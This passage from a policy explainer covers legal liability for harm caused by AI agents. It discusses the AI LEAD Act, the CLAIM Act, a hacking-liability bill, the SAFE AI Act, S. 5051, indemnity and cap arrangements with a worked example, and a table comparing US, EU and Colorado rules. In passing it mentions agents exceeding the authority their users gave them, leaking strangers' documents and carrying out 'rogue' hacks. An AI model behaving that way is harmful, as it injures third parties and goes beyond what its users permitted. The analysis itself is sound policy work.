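If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay everything the developer would have owed. Read literally, this rule could make an ordinary user pay for a foreign developer's mistake. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claims against a deployer that did neither of those things.

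Some of the bill's drafting would cause trouble. When both parties contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion it caused, which is normally called several liability. The headings refer to harm to businesses, but the list of who may sue mentions only individuals and public officials, not companies. The bill also has no rule for reducing damages when the victim was careless.

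PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as waiting in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* shows no progress beyond introduction. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Newer proposals and the White House's view

Proposals from autumn 2026 focus more on agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That could help the strangers whose documents leaked in the hypothetical about Alice's assistant, where every company may have been careful. Under the AI LEAD Act, those strangers would still have to prove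 carelessness, a defect or a broken promise.

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill about hacking. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc reports. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the liability would be civil and criminal and would extend to the agents' operators. Several senators argue that this liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

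The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and leave stronger state laws in place, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

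Another bill, S. 5051, would have a federal agency identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and what its user has authorised. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes over liability to remain when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority. Better records would make clear what the user permitted, but they would not settle who should pay when the permission itself was unclear.

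The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's article, which cites a Bloomberg report. He and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law can do this.

The law professor Gabriel Weil is less confident. Stanciuc reports that he warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. His point is strongest for the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Negligence law doesn't require intent, but it has gaps for purely economic loss and for accidents where nobody was at fault. Those gaps matter more if the threat of lawsuits is to replace regulation. A strict liability rule like Trahan's would fit Bessent's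 stated principle better than existing law does.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can also agree among themselves who will bear a loss. In an indemnity, one company promises to reimburse another for certain claims. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other. Neither reduces what a victim outside the contract can collect, because the victim never agreed to it.

Suppose an agent causes a stranger $100,000 in damage, and a jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the deployer 40%. Both can pay, and they are jointly and severally liable. In the table, the victim collects everything from the deployer, and the companies' contract is valid and covers their claims against each other.

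| Contract between the companies | Victim receives | Developer finally bears | Deployer finally bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No relevant term | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Deployer indemnifies developer | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer indemnifies deployer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Developer's liability to deployer capped at $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The same cap could, however, limit the claim of a victim who signed the contract. If the agent had destroyed the deployer's own data, the cap could cut the deployer's claim from $60,000 to $10,000. A developer that relies on an indemnity from a small customer still bears the loss if the customer goes bankrupt, so it may want the customer to carry insurance.

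Indemnities can be useful when they put the loss on the company best able to prevent it. But a large developer may have the bargaining power to make a small deployer pay for flaws that only the developer can fix, which gives the developer less reason to fix them.

Laws differ in how they restrict contracts that shift liability. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But a small software company can get a manufacturer that uses its component to waive the right to recover from the software company any compensation it pays. The victim loses nothing, because the manufacturer of the whole product remains liable.

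Colorado voids any term that indemnifies a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory acts. However, a developer can enforce a customer's promise to cover its costs if the developer supplied the required documents and the customer used the system in a way that the developer had not intended or sold it for. Companies may still buy insurance. The AI LEAD Act would go further by making any term in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if it unreasonably limits liability for harm from the product.

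### The four sources of fault under each set of rules

| Source of fault | Existing US tort law | EU directive | Colorado SB 26-189 (discrimination only) | AI LEAD Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Negligence, or a product defect if the agent is a product | Manufacturer liable if the data made the product unsafe; presumptions may help with proof | Counts towards the developer's share if the use was one it intended or promoted | Part of the design, so the developer is liable for carelessness or a dangerous defect |
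| Design | Same claims; many states require an alternative design | Manufacturer liable for lack of expected safety, including after updates | Same as for training data | Developer liable; careless-design claims usually need an alternative design |
| Deployment | Negligence by the deployer | Left to national law, unless the deployer substantially modified the product | Deployer bears its relative fault, and is alone responsible for uses the developer did not intend or promote | Deployer liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of an insolvent developer |
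| User's instructions | Negligence by the user; lower or no damages if the user is the victim | Can reduce the user's own claim, but not a stranger's claim against the manufacturer | No separate share; an employee's instructions would probably count as the deployer's | User counts as a deployer and is normally liable only for intentional misuse or substantial modification |
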